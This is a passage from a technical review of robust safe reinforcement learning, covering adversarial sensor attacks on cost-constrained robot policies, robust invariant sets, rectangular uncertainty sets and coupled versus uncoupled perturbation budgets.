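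In one test, a small grid had a short path to the goal that ran past dangerous squares and a longer one that avoided them. In a deterministic training environment, a non-robust method with the same kind of cost limit learned the short path, which is risky when the floor is slippery, while the new method learned the long one. In another test, a car had to climb a hill without exceeding a set speed, and the new method incurred much less cost when gravity was 20% stronger than normal.

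Ma and colleagues also compared three robust methods on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, with a limit on energy use. Robust training on reward alone earned the most reward but broke the energy limit. The other two methods, their own and one based on a Lagrange multiplier, took the limit into account, and theirs earned more reward.

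## Keeping safety limits when observations or forces are attacked, 2022 to 2025

The robust constrained methods described so far protect a cost limit against changes in how the system responds, but false observations can also cause violations. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, trained simulated robots to stay within a cost limit of 5 per episode, then slightly altered their sensor readings. On a task that rewards a car for driving fast below a speed limit, the average cost per 200-step episode rose from 0.16 to 184.

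### Tempting policies

Liu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy that meets the cost limit. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, because no policy that meets it can earn more than the best one that does. In the driving task, the tempting policies exceed the speed limit. If a problem has no tempting policies, the agent can maximise reward and ignore the cost.

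When tempting policies exist, the best safe policy has an average cost equal to the limit. Suppose the limit is 5, a safe policy earns 500 at a cost of 3, and a tempting policy earns 600 at a cost of 23. An agent that tosses a weighted coin before each episode and follows the tempting policy 10% of the time has an average cost of 5 and earns 510, so the original safe policy wasn't the best. The same argument applies to any safe policy whose average cost is below the limit. The agent must be able to remember the result of the toss throughout the episode, but Liu and colleagues expect that in most environments a policy without this memory can also reach the limit exactly.

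Any attack that raises the expected cost of a policy at its cost limit makes it unsafe. This can't fully explain the experiments, because the trained policies were mostly well below the limit. In four of the six tasks, their average cost without an attack was about 1.3 or less. More likely, the attacks worked because the robots operated close to the physical boundary. For example, a car driving just below the speed limit incurs no cost until it speeds up slightly, and then it incurs one at every step. The attack on the car raised its reward, which mainly measures distance covered, by only 11%.

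### Maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks

Let $\pi\circ\nu$ stand for a policy $\pi$ that acts on the false readings $\nu(s)$. Liu and colleagues propose two attacks:

$$\nu_{\text{MC}}=\arg\max_{\nu}V_c^{\pi\circ\nu},\qquad \nu_{\text{MR}}=\arg\max_{\nu}V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}.$$

The maximum-cost attack $\nu_{\text{MC}}$ raises the agent's cost as far as the attack budget allows. The maximum-reward attack $\nu_{\text{MR}}$ raises the agent's reward as far as possible, which is normally the goal of training. If it raises the reward of the best safe policy, the resulting behaviour is tempting, meaning it has a higher reward than any safe policy can reach, so it must break the safety limit. A safe policy with a lower reward than the best one may gain reward without breaking the limit.

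In practice, both attacks use a critic, a network that estimates the long-run reward or cost of an action:

$$\nu_{\text{MC}}(s)=\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big],\qquad \nu_{\text{MR}}(s)=\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The policy chooses an action from the false reading $\tilde s$, but $Q$ gives the value of that action in the true state $s$. A gradient search of up to 200 steps finds the false reading in about 10 milliseconds.

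The critics estimate what happens when nobody attacks the policy. Each perturbation is therefore the most harmful one only if no others follow, so the practical attack can be weaker than the exact maximum, although one of the paper's proofs treats the two as identical. In experiments on policies without a defence, the maximum-reward attack caused clearly more cost than the practical maximum-cost attack in three of the six tasks, which couldn't happen if the latter found the true maximum. In Ant-Run, a running task for a four-legged robot, the costs were 121 and 66 respectively.

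A maximum-reward attack can also be hard to notice. An operator can easily monitor speed or distance to the goal, but a safety signal may show nothing until a collision occurs. Liu and colleagues point out that a car may not look faulty if it arrives early rather than late. They call an attack stealthy if it doesn't lower the reward, though they acknowledge that a stricter definition would also exclude attacks that raise it suspiciously. Even by the looser definition, the attack was stealthy in only four of the six tasks. In one of the other two, where a drone was supposed to fly in a circle, the reward dropped from 707 to 122, which any operator would notice.

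Attacks designed to lower reward often leave the agent within its cost limit. On Ant-Run, an attack that minimised reward reduced it by 180, but the average cost was only 0.03, probably because a slower robot stays below the speed limit. Zhang and colleagues' attack, which changes the agent's action as much as possible, produced a cost of 0.04 on the car's running task, compared with 16.7 for random noise. It produced a cost of 48 for the drone on the same task, so such attacks can still compromise safety. But an agent trained only against the reward-minimising attack would seldom encounter the readings that make a robot exceed its limit.

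Liu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the cost under attack, for a policy that meets the limit $d$ without one:

$$V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}\le d+2L\varepsilon C\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

$C$ is the largest cost at one step, and $p$ is the largest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The product $L\varepsilon$ limits how far an allowed reading can shift the action probabilities. Like Zhang and colleagues' bound on lost reward, this bound is lower for smoother policies but too loose to certify one. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.995, it falls below the highest possible cost only if no reading shifts the probabilities by more than about 0.1%. Avoiding unsafe states hardly changes the bound, because $p$ is at most 1 and the term added to it is 199, although Liu and colleagues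 take $p$ as a reason to avoid them.

### Training a safe policy under attack

The training objective requires the policy to meet its limit against every allowed adversary:

$$\max_\pi V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}\le d\quad\text{for all }\nu .$$

The algorithm approximates this with one of the two attacks and repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays a batch of episodes in which it acts on the perturbed readings.
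2. PPO updates the policy by the Lagrangian method, with a feedback controller that adjusts the multiplier according to the measured cost.
3. The algorithm updates the two critics, recomputes the attack from them and increases the budget $\varepsilon$ a little until it reaches its full size.

The budget starts small because a strong adversary at the start might prevent the agent from exploring. The same adversary affects both reward and cost, so the method doesn't estimate the lowest reward possible under attack. It aims to keep cost within the safety limit, regardless of how much reward remains under that attack.

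A policy that meets the safety limit under the true maximum-cost attack also meets it under every other attack within the budget, since none can cause more cost. Meeting the limit under the true maximum-reward attack guarantees only that no allowed attack can make the policy tempting, and a policy that earns little reward can still be unsafe. Because the attacks used in practice may miss the true maximum, neither guarantee strictly applies to the trained networks.

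Liu and colleagues tested a car, a drone and a four-legged robot (Ant) on two tasks. The running task rewards speed between two boundaries and has a speed limit. The circle task rewards the robot for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region. Attacks could change each number in an observation by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and Ant. The table compares ordinary safe training with training under each attack. "Highest cost" is the largest average cost under any of five attacks: random noise, the two new attacks, the largest-action-change attack, and a version of that attack used only in risky states.

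| Task | Clean reward: ordinary | Clean reward: trained on max-cost | Clean reward: trained on max-reward | Highest cost: ordinary | Highest cost: trained on max-cost | Highest cost: trained on max-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 506 | 498 | 184 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 263 | 226 | 79 | 13.5 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 615 | 596 | 121 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270 | 275 | 89 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
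| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310 | 358 | 42 | 11.2 | 12.3 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 122 | 123 | 81 | 9.0 | 5.7 |

Training on either the maximum-cost or the maximum-reward attack greatly reduced the highest cost, but often not to the limit of 5. Policies trained on the maximum-cost attack met the limit under that attack in all six tasks, but exceeded it under the maximum-reward attack in five. Training on the maximum-reward attack kept the highest cost within the limit in three tasks. The loss in reward was between 10% and 56% of what ordinary safe training earned without an attack.

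Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty, combined with a cost limit, kept more of the reward but gave uneven protection. On Ant-Run, the agent earned 700 without an attack, but its cost under the maximum-reward attack was 123, no lower than with ordinary safe training. On Car-Run, the penalty reduced the highest cost from 184 to 14. When Liu and colleagues computed the penalty on readings from the maximum-reward attack, training often collapsed, and the drone earned 0.3 on the running task. They explain that the penalty makes the policy respond to high-reward readings as it does in less rewarding states, which stops the agent from exploring better behaviour.

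The loss of reward also depends on the underlying algorithm. With FOCOPS, another method for learning under a cost limit, the ordinary Car-Circle policy earned a reward of 304. Training on the maximum-reward attack kept the reward about the same, at 306, and cut the highest cost under three attacks from 49 to 1.6. The ordinary FOCOPS policy had less reward to lose, since it earned far less than the 447 in the table.

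Liu and colleagues computed the two new attacks separately for each trained policy, so the defence faced more than the perturbations used in training. But they didn't train an attacker to plan over whole episodes, as PA-AD does, and such an attacker might well push the costs higher. The perturbation set $B(s)$ depends only on the current state, not on earlier perturbations.

### Robust invariant sets

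A cost limit allows some unsafe steps as long as the average cost stays low. In *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) impose the stricter requirement that the agent be safe at every step, whatever force the adversary applies. They define a safety margin $h(x)$ that is positive or zero when the state $x$ is safe and negative when it is unsafe. For a car that must stay within 1.5 metres of the lane centre, the margin could be 1.5 minus its distance from the centre in metres.

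Being safe now isn't enough, because a car can be in its lane and already too fast to stay there. The method therefore computes the smallest margin that the agent will ever have if it plays as well as possible against the worst disturbance:

$$V_h^*(x)=\max_\pi\min_\mu\min_{t\ge 0}h(x_t),\qquad x_0=x .$$

Here $\mu$ is the adversary's rule for choosing disturbances. The states with $V_h^*(x)\ge 0$ form the maximal robust invariant set, from which the agent can stay safe forever. From any other state, the adversary can eventually force a violation, even if the agent is currently safe.

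Li and colleagues checked their method on a point that moves along a line and must stay within 2 units of the centre, at a speed of at most 2. The agent can accelerate or brake by up to 1, and the disturbance can add up to 0.5 in either direction. Without a disturbance, a point moving outwards at speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop. Against the worst disturbance, the net braking force is only 0.5, so the point needs $v^2$. A point at position 1 with an outward speed of 1.2 has 1 unit of room left. It could stop in 0.72 without a disturbance but would need 1.44 against the worst one, so it lies outside the robust invariant set.

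By this calculation, an agent can stay safe when it starts in five sixths of the currently safe states without a disturbance, and in two thirds of them with one. The boundaries the neural networks learned closely matched the known ones in both cases.

For systems with no simple formula, the method uses a recursion. The smallest future margin is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next state $x'$ onwards:

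$$V_h^*(x)=\min\Big\{h(x),\ \max_u\min_a V_h^*(x')\Big\},$$

where $u$ is the agent's action and $a$ is the disturbance. Unlike the usual Bellman equation, this one has no discount factor to make repeated updates converge. Li and colleagues add one:

$$V_h(x)\leftarrow(1-\gamma_h)\,h(x)+\gamma_h\min\Big\{h(x),\ \max_u\min_a V_h(x')\Big\}.$$

They prove that repeated updates now converge, and that the resulting value approaches the true one as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1. For any smaller $\gamma_h$, any error makes the state look safer than it is, because the current margin gets extra weight and is never less than the smallest margin from now on. For example, suppose the margin is 0.2 now, becomes −0.001 at the next step and stays there. With $\gamma_h=0.99$, the value is about +0.001, so the method counts the state as safe although a violation is certain. The factor therefore has to be very close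 to 1, especially if small violations matter.

The policy that maximises $V_h$ stays as far from danger as possible and may never do anything useful. Li and colleagues therefore train a separate policy for reward that can take any action with a non-negative safety value. They combine this with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that also rewards randomness in the agent's actions, and call the result SAC-RIS. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the restriction, but the practical loss multiplies it by the average safety value over the sampled states. Training therefore constrains only an average again, and a large margin in one state can offset a negative value in another.

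Li and colleagues tested SAC-RIS on two simulated tasks. In the first, a cart had to reach a target while keeping a pole within 0.2 radians of upright. In the second, a quadrotor had to follow a circle while staying between two heights. The disturbance could be up to half as strong as the agent's control. Against the adversary that SAC-RIS had learned, its final policies had no violations, while two safe methods trained without disturbances had many. Without an adversary, SAC-RIS earned about as much reward as the other two. The paper reports these results only as curves, averaged over five training runs.

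The test favours SAC-RIS because it had trained against this adversary and the other methods hadn't. The test also doesn't show how well a new adversary trained against the final SAC-RIS policy would do. SAC-RIS often broke the safety limits during training, so Li and colleagues recommend training it only in a simulator. The disturbance set contains the same range of forces at every step, regardless of which forces were applied earlier.

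### Separate adversaries for safety and reward

SAC-RIS has a single adversary, which attacks safety and may leave the agent unprepared for disturbances that merely lower its reward. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, added an adversary for reward. Their theoretical method alternates between two policies:

1. The safety policy learns to keep the largest possible margin against the worst disturbance. Its safety values determine the current robust invariant set and the actions that keep the agent inside it.
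2. Inside the set, the task policy maximises its worst-case reward, using only those actions. Outside the set, it copies the safety policy, because a violation may be unavoidable and the aim is to make it as small as possible.

This avoids the conflict between the worst cases for reward and for cost that arises when one adversary attacks the sum of reward and penalised cost. Every action left to the task policy is safe against any disturbance, so the reward adversary can't cause a violation. Maximising reward then becomes an ordinary two-player game with fewer actions in each state. Li and colleagues prove that both policies converge to the optimal ones if states and actions are finite and the system's response is deterministic.

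The neural-network version, dually robust actor-critic (DRAC), has no such guarantee. It trains one adversary network for safety and another for reward, and picks one at random at each step during data collection. DRAC also replaces the single multiplier of SAC-RIS with a network that outputs a multiplier for each state, so a large margin in one state is less likely to hide a violation in another. In states outside the current set, training pushes the multiplier towards a fixed maximum, so safety outweighs reward there.

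Li and colleagues compared DRAC with five other methods on a cart with a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker. The car had to stay between two boundaries, and the walker had to keep its torso nearly upright and at a height of 1.0 to 1.8 units. Disturbances could reach half the strength of the agent's control on the cart and a quarter on the car. The walker's adversary pushed its torso and both feet.

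Only DRAC and SAC-RIS stayed safe without an adversary, with the safety adversary and with the reward adversary. A method like that of Pinto and colleagues, with a bonus for safe steps added to the reward, heavily violated the safety limits even without an adversary. A larger bonus might have worked better, but the result shows that adding some reward for safety isn't enough. Two methods that handle safety separately from reward but train without disturbances were safe only without an adversary.

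SAC-RIS wasn't trained against the reward adversary but stayed safe under its attack, which is good evidence for the invariant-set approach, since that approach is meant to cover every allowed disturbance. DRAC earned considerably more reward than SAC-RIS, as expected when training includes a reward adversary. As with SAC-RIS, the results are learning curves over five runs, and the test adversaries were the ones DRAC had learned. Li and colleagues don't report tests against new adversaries trained to attack each finished policy. The disturbances DRAC allows at each step also don't depend on earlier disturbances.

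### Average safety and safety in every state

A policy can be safe by one of these definitions and unsafe by the other. The lane-keeping car can spend 10 steps outside the lane in every episode and stay within its cost limit, but a single step outside breaks the stricter requirement. Cost is never negative, so an expected cost of zero means that violations have zero probability. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that methods based on expected cost can't achieve zero violations.

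A cost of 0 or 1 is difficult to use in practice because it stays at 0 until a violation occurs, whereas the margin $h(x)$ shrinks as the car approaches the edge. With a cost limit of zero, the Lagrange multiplier can also never fall, because the measured cost is never below the limit.

Requiring safety in every state takes stronger assumptions than setting a cost limit. Someone must define a useful safety margin, and the disturbance must be weak enough for the agent to resist. If a rare gust can push a car out of its lane from any position, the robust invariant set is empty, and no policy can guarantee that the car stays in its lane. A cost limit can still distinguish a car that leaves its lane once a year from one that leaves it every day.

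In theory, the stricter requirement can't raise the best possible reward, because it rules out more policies. Yet Li and colleagues found that DRAC earned more than the two safe methods trained without disturbances, even when nothing was attacked. Those methods were also safe in that condition, so DRAC's advantage must come from better learning, and the experiment doesn't measure how much reward is lost to safety. The losses of 10% to 56% in Liu and colleagues' tests are more informative, although they reflect both the reward lost to robustness and the quality of training.

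The two approaches also protect against different attacks. SAC-RIS and DRAC choose actions from the true state, and their adversaries apply forces. If an adversary falsifies the sensor readings instead, the reported state may be inside the robust invariant set when the true state is outside it, and an action that would be safe in the reported state may violate a safety constraint in the true one.

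## What it means to assume that perturbations are independent across time steps

"Independent across time steps" can describe random noise drawn separately at each step, or an adversary whose budget at each step doesn't depend on its earlier choices. A third assumption, the rectangular uncertainty set, is easy to confuse with both. It concerns states instead of time, and means that the system's worst response in one state doesn't restrict its worst response in another.

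### A car with a faulty position sensor

A small model of a car shows how much the choice of assumption matters. Let $x_t$ be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres and $\delta_t$ the error of its position sensor. The car reads $x_t+\delta_t$ and steers back by a multiple $k$ of that reading, so its next offset is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-k(x_t+\delta_t)=(1-k)x_t-k\delta_t .$$

The error is at most 0.2 in size, and the car leaves its lane beyond 0.25. An uncoupled adversary may pick any such error at each step. A coupled adversary starts from zero and may change the error by at most 0.04 per step. If the car starts in the centre, its offset is

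$$x_t=-k\big[\delta_{t-1}+(1-k)\delta_{t-2}+(1-k)^2\delta_{t-3}+\dots\big].$$

With $k=0.5$, all the coefficients have the same sign, so the errors move the car furthest from the centre when they also share a sign. A steady error of 0.2 moves the car 0.2 off centre. If each error of size 0.2 is instead equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the offset has a standard deviation of about 0.115, and the car spends half its time within 0.1 of the centre.

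With $k=1.2$, the car overshoots, so the coefficients alternate in sign, and so do the most harmful errors. If the errors are uncoupled, the worst offset is $0.2\times1.2/(1-0.2)=0.3$. Two errors of opposite sign are enough to take the car from the centre to 0.288, which is outside the lane.

A coupled adversary can't reverse the error so quickly. To find its best result, take the terms in pairs:

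$$1.2\,\delta_{t-1}-0.24\,\delta_{t-2}=0.96\,\delta_{t-1}+0.24\,(\delta_{t-1}-\delta_{t-2})\le 0.192+0.0096=0.2016 .$$

The bound on each earlier pair is 0.04 times the bound on the pair after it, so the total is at most $0.2016/0.96=0.21$. Even if the first error could already be 0.2, the offset would reach only 0.24, on the first step.

| $k$ | Random errors of ±0.2 (standard deviation) | Steady error of 0.2 | Worst coupled errors | Worst uncoupled errors |
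|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.245 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Tests with random noise understate the danger of steady errors, especially for slow controllers. A steady error pushes the controllers with $k=0.1$ and $k=1$ equally far, but under random noise the one with $k=0.1$ seems more than four times as safe because it averages the noise out.

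The uncoupled budget has the opposite fault. A designer who relied on it would reject $k=1.2$, although coupled errors can't push that car out of its lane and it removes 80% of an offset per step, compared with 50% for $k=0.5$. In this model the rejection does no harm, since $k=1$ is faster still and is safe under both budgets. But it can slow correction slightly if the designer can't set $k$ exactly. Suppose the car's load varies, so that $k$ may be anywhere between some lowest value and 1.5 times that value. The best range is then 0.8 to 1.2, which leaves at most 20% of an offset after each step. The uncoupled budget rules out any $k$ above 1.11, so the best range becomes 0.74 to 1.11, and up to 26% may remain.

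### Rectangular uncertainty sets

In a robust decision process, the transition rule may be any member of an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$. The set is rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action:

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{s,a}.$$

The name comes from geometry. In a rectangle, any allowed value of one coordinate can be combined with any allowed value of the other, but in a disc, an extreme value of one coordinate narrows the range of the other.

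Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP*, credit Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui (both 2005) with solving such problems by dynamic programming. This method works out the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it:

$$V(s)=\max_a\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')\Big].$$

The minimisation splits into a small problem for each state and action. Because $\mathcal P$ is rectangular, the separate minimisers together form a transition rule in $\mathcal P$, so a single system can attain the worst case at every state and action.

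If the set isn't rectangular, the separate worst cases may contradict each other. Suppose a road has two exposed bends. A car skids at the first if the wind blows from the left, which has probability $p$, and at the second if it blows from the right, which has probability $1-p$. We know only that $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and is the same at both bends. The expected number of skids is 1 for any $p$. Dynamic programming takes the worst case at each bend separately, using $p = 0.9$ at the first and $p = 0.1$ at the second, which gives 1.8. A planner using it would avoid this road in favour of one with 1.2 expected skids.

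Dong and colleagues also describe a looser kind of rectangularity, in which the adversary's choices are separate for each state but not for each action. In their version, the stricter kind gives each action its own budget of $\rho$, while the looser kind gives the $A$ actions in a state a shared budget of $A\rho$, which the adversary may concentrate on one of them. The agent may then need to randomise its actions so that the adversary doesn't know which one to target.

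Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that this looser condition is also necessary for dynamic programming to work in general. If a convex and compact set isn't rectangular by state, dynamic programming gives the wrong value for some choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor, though it may still give the right value in a particular problem.

### Why general sets are hard

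For general uncertainty sets, the worst case is hard to compute even for a fixed policy. In *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) cite a theorem that deciding whether this worst case exceeds a given value is NP-hard, even if the set is a convex polyhedron. Dong and colleagues credit Wiesemann and colleagues (2013) with showing that general robust problems are NP-hard.

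Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and co-authors, that uses $n$ towns connected by one-way roads. The agent starts in its home town, earns 1 whenever it is there, and has no choices to make. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1, as must those of the roads out. The rule for incoming roads links the states, so the set of allowed probabilities isn't rectangular.

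The adversary wants to keep the agent away from home, but the rule limits the average time between visits home to at most $n$ steps. For a given average, discounting makes regular visits worth less to the agent than irregular ones, so the agent's total can't fall below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. The adversary can achieve this minimum only if the agent always returns after exactly $n$ steps, which requires a round trip through every town. Computing the worst case would therefore show whether such a round trip exists. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which has no known efficient solution.

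Non-rectangular sets often describe real uncertainty better than rectangular ones. When a developer estimates transition probabilities from data, the smallest region likely to contain the true values is roughly an ellipsoid. A box around it also contains corners where every estimate is wrong by the maximum amount at once. Li, Kuhn and Sutter point out that value iteration, the usual form of dynamic programming, effectively replaces the set with such a box, so it overstates how badly a policy can perform and yields an overcautious one. They propose several algorithms that work on the original set. One finds a policy's exact worst case but is slow, and a faster one has an error that grows with how far the set is from rectangular.

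With some linked sets, the problem can be solved efficiently under an extra condition. In one family, the adversary chooses a few shared distributions, and every transition is a fixed mixture of them. Grand-Clément notes that the original papers on this family claim efficient solutions, and shows that the claim holds if the reward doesn't depend on the next state. Without that condition, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single shared distribution, according to a proof he found with ChatGPT's help.

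These hardness results sometimes justify assuming a rectangular set, but they don't justify ignoring gradual change. The problems behind these results are hard because one choice of probabilities has to satisfy a rule across all states at once. A limit on how far a perturbation may move from the previous one links only consecutive steps, so there is much less to keep track of.

### Why an uncoupled guarantee covers coupled perturbations

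Let $\mathcal U$ be the set of all perturbation sequences that keep to the per-step budget, and $\mathcal C$ the set of those that also change gradually:

$$\mathcal U=\{(p_0,p_1,\dots):\|p_t\|\le\varepsilon\},\qquad \mathcal C=\{(p_0,p_1,\dots)\in\mathcal U:\|p_t-p_{t-1}\|\le\bar\varepsilon\}.$$

The extra condition can only remove sequences, so every coupled sequence is also an uncoupled one. For any fixed policy, it follows that

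$$\max_{\mathcal C}V_c\le\max_{\mathcal U}V_c,\qquad \min_{\mathcal C}V_r\ge\min_{\mathcal U}V_r .$$

A policy that stays within its cost limit against every uncoupled adversary also does so against every coupled one. The converse is false, and the car with $k=1.2$ is a counterexample. The two sets of adversaries are the same if $\bar\varepsilon$ is at least $2\varepsilon$, because even a full reversal of the perturbation, a change of $2\varepsilon$, is then allowed.

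Suppose an experiment finds that a policy trained against uncoupled perturbations breaks its cost limit under a coupled attack. The uncoupled set already includes that attack, so either the policy never met the limit in the uncoupled worst case, or the training adversary failed to find that worst case. The second explanation is plausible, because a learned adversary may never learn to hold a small error steady for a hundred steps.

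The case for coupled training must therefore be that it produces a less cautious policy or makes the relevant attacks easier to find, not that it covers more attacks.

The argument also assumes that the uncoupled adversary can produce every coupled sequence. A coupled adversary has to store its last perturbation, while the adversary in Zhang and colleagues' model uses only the current state. An adversary without memory might seem to miss some coupled attacks that do more harm.

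### When memory helps the adversary

Against a fixed policy without memory, it misses nothing. Let $V(s)$ be the policy's worst-case value, where the adversary picks the most harmful perturbation $p$ in each state:

$$V(s)=\min_{\|p\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma V(s')\mid s,p\big].$$

Now take any other adversary, with as much memory as it likes. Whatever it remembers, it still has to choose a perturbation within the budget, so at each step

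$$\mathbb E[r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})]\ge \mathbb E[V(s_t)] .$$

If we multiply the inequality for step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and sum over all steps, the values of the later states cancel, leaving the expected total reward on one side and $V(s_0)$ on the other. So no adversary can push the reward below $V(s_0)$, and the adversary that picks the minimiser in each state reaches this bound without memory. The same proof works for cost, with a maximum in place of the minimum. Grand-Clément uses this kind of argument for transition probabilities that change over time.

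In the car example with $k=0.5$, the adversary's best rule is to report the car as 0.2 closer to the centre than it is, which can place it past the centre. The car then drifts to one side and stays there, so the error is the same at every step. With $k=1.2$, the best rule is to report the car as 0.2 farther out than it is. The car then overshoots the centre each time, so the error changes sign at every step. Both sequences of errors are completely predictable, even though neither rule uses information from earlier steps.

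The proof requires that the adversary see the current state before it chooses, and that the policy either have no memory or let the adversary see its memory. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the adversary doesn't see the current state. A system has two states, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the system stays where it is. At each step, the adversary chooses a single probability that the next state will be the first one, whatever the current state is. By alternating between 0 and 1, it can make the system switch every time, so the agent receives nothing. If it has to use the same probability throughout, the agent always receives some reward, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the total is at least about 5 out of a possible 10. An adversary that sees the current state needs no memory here, because it can always send the system to the other state.

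Grand-Clément shows that, for rectangular sets, a memoryless policy has the same worst case whether the adversary fixes the transition rule once or changes it at every step after seeing the state. This is why rectangularity is easily confused with independence over time. But a rectangular set doesn't imply that anything changes over time. If the rule is fixed, the transition probabilities at a state are the same on every visit.

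For an agent with memory, the difference can be large. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent chooses between two actions at every other step, and the adversary decides which action leads to a reward of 1 and which leads to nothing. If the adversary must decide once for the whole episode, an agent that tosses a coin each time earns 2.4 on average with $\gamma=0.9$, while one that remembers its first result earns 4.3. If the adversary may decide again each time, the agent can do no better than tossing a coin. An uncoupled budget therefore removes the benefit of learning about a lasting disturbance.

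### Adding the last perturbation to the state

A coupled adversary's options depend on its last perturbation, so the remedy is to add that perturbation to the state. If $q$ is the last perturbation, the worst-case value of a fixed policy becomes

$$V(s,q)=\min_{\substack{\|p\|\le\varepsilon\\ \|p-q\|\le\bar\varepsilon}}\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma V(s',p)\mid s,p\big].$$

The enlarged state $(s,q)$ includes the previous perturbation $q$, so the perturbation chosen now, $p$, becomes part of the next state. The adversary's available choices depend only on the enlarged state, so it again faces an ordinary decision process. If the agent can also see $q$, the problem is an ordinary two-player game, and the usual methods apply.

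Including the previous perturbation in the state makes the state larger. If the sensor error in the car example moves in steps of 0.04 between −0.2 and 0.2, it has 11 possible values, and the table of values becomes 11 times as large. With ten separate sensors, the table would grow by a factor of $11^{10}$, or about 26 billion. A neural network doesn't need a table, but it has to learn from more inputs. For the simulated robot Ant, an attack on all 111 readings would double the number of inputs.

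The harder problem is that the agent usually can't see $q$. How much it can infer depends on where the perturbation enters. Suppose a crosswind moves the car by $w_t$ at each step, with the same limits of 0.2 on its size and 0.04 on its change:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t .$$

The car sees its true position and knows its own steering command $u_t$, so after each step it can work out what the wind was. If it steers back to the centre and cancels the last gust, with $u_t=-x_t-w_{t-1}$, its next offset is $w_t-w_{t-1}$, which is at most 0.04 when the wind changes gradually. If it only steers back to the centre, the offset could reach 0.2. But a policy designed for gradual change can do much worse than one that isn't if the wind changes abruptly. If the wind can reverse at full strength, the car that cancels the last gust may end up 0.4 off centre, well outside its lane.

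A false sensor reading gives the car less information. From successive readings, the car can tell how much the error has changed, but it can tell how large the error is only if it knows exactly where it started and how it has moved since. As with ATLA, the agent's best policy may therefore need memory. Training methods for gradual perturbations, such as GRAD and time-constrained robust decision processes, have to deal with this difference in information.

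### Budgets over a whole episode

Other limits on the adversary span more than two steps. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, objected that rectangular sets assume the worst in every state at once, which rarely happens. They call such sets "uncoupled" across states. They instead set a cap $D$ on the number of times the system may deviate from its normal behaviour.

The difficulty of the problem depends on when the adversary has to choose. If it must pick the deviating states in advance, and the agent can't observe the deviations, the problem is NP-hard, although it becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. If the adversary chooses as the episode unfolds, and the agent sees each deviation afterwards, the problem is easy to solve. The method adds the number of deviations left, $d$, to the state and works backwards from the end:

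$$v_t(s,d)=\max_a\min\Big\{\hat r+\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,v_{t+1}(s',d),\;\min_{(p,r)\in\mathcal U_s}\Big[r+\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v_{t+1}(s',d-1)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The hats mark the normal reward and transition probabilities, and $\mathcal U_s$ contains the possible deviations in state $s$. At each step, the adversary either leaves the system unchanged and keeps its budget, or uses one deviation. Once the remaining budget $d$ reaches zero, it can no longer deviate.

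Mannor and colleagues also give a way to choose $D$. If deviations occur independently, with an average total of $m$, then with probability at least $1-\eta$ their number is no more than

$$m+\frac13\log\frac1\eta\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\,m}{\log(1/\eta)}}\right).$$

If a deviation has a 5% chance of occurring each day over 100 days, $m$ is 5, and the formula gives 11 deviations at 95% confidence, while a rectangular set would allow 100.

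The method was tested on a simulated shop that orders stock for 100 days and occasionally has a rush of 20 customers. With a suitable $D$, such as the expected number of rushes, the policy did about as well as one that knew the probability of a rush. Policies that ignored rushes or prepared for one every day did worse. Because the rushes were random, the test measures average performance and not protection against a deliberate attacker.

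The agent has to know when a deviation has occurred. Mannor and colleagues give the example of a helicopter pilot, who can see a storm. An agent with a subtly wrong sensor gets no such signal. Grand-Clément calls this requirement a significant departure from the usual robust model, where the agent observes only states and its own actions.

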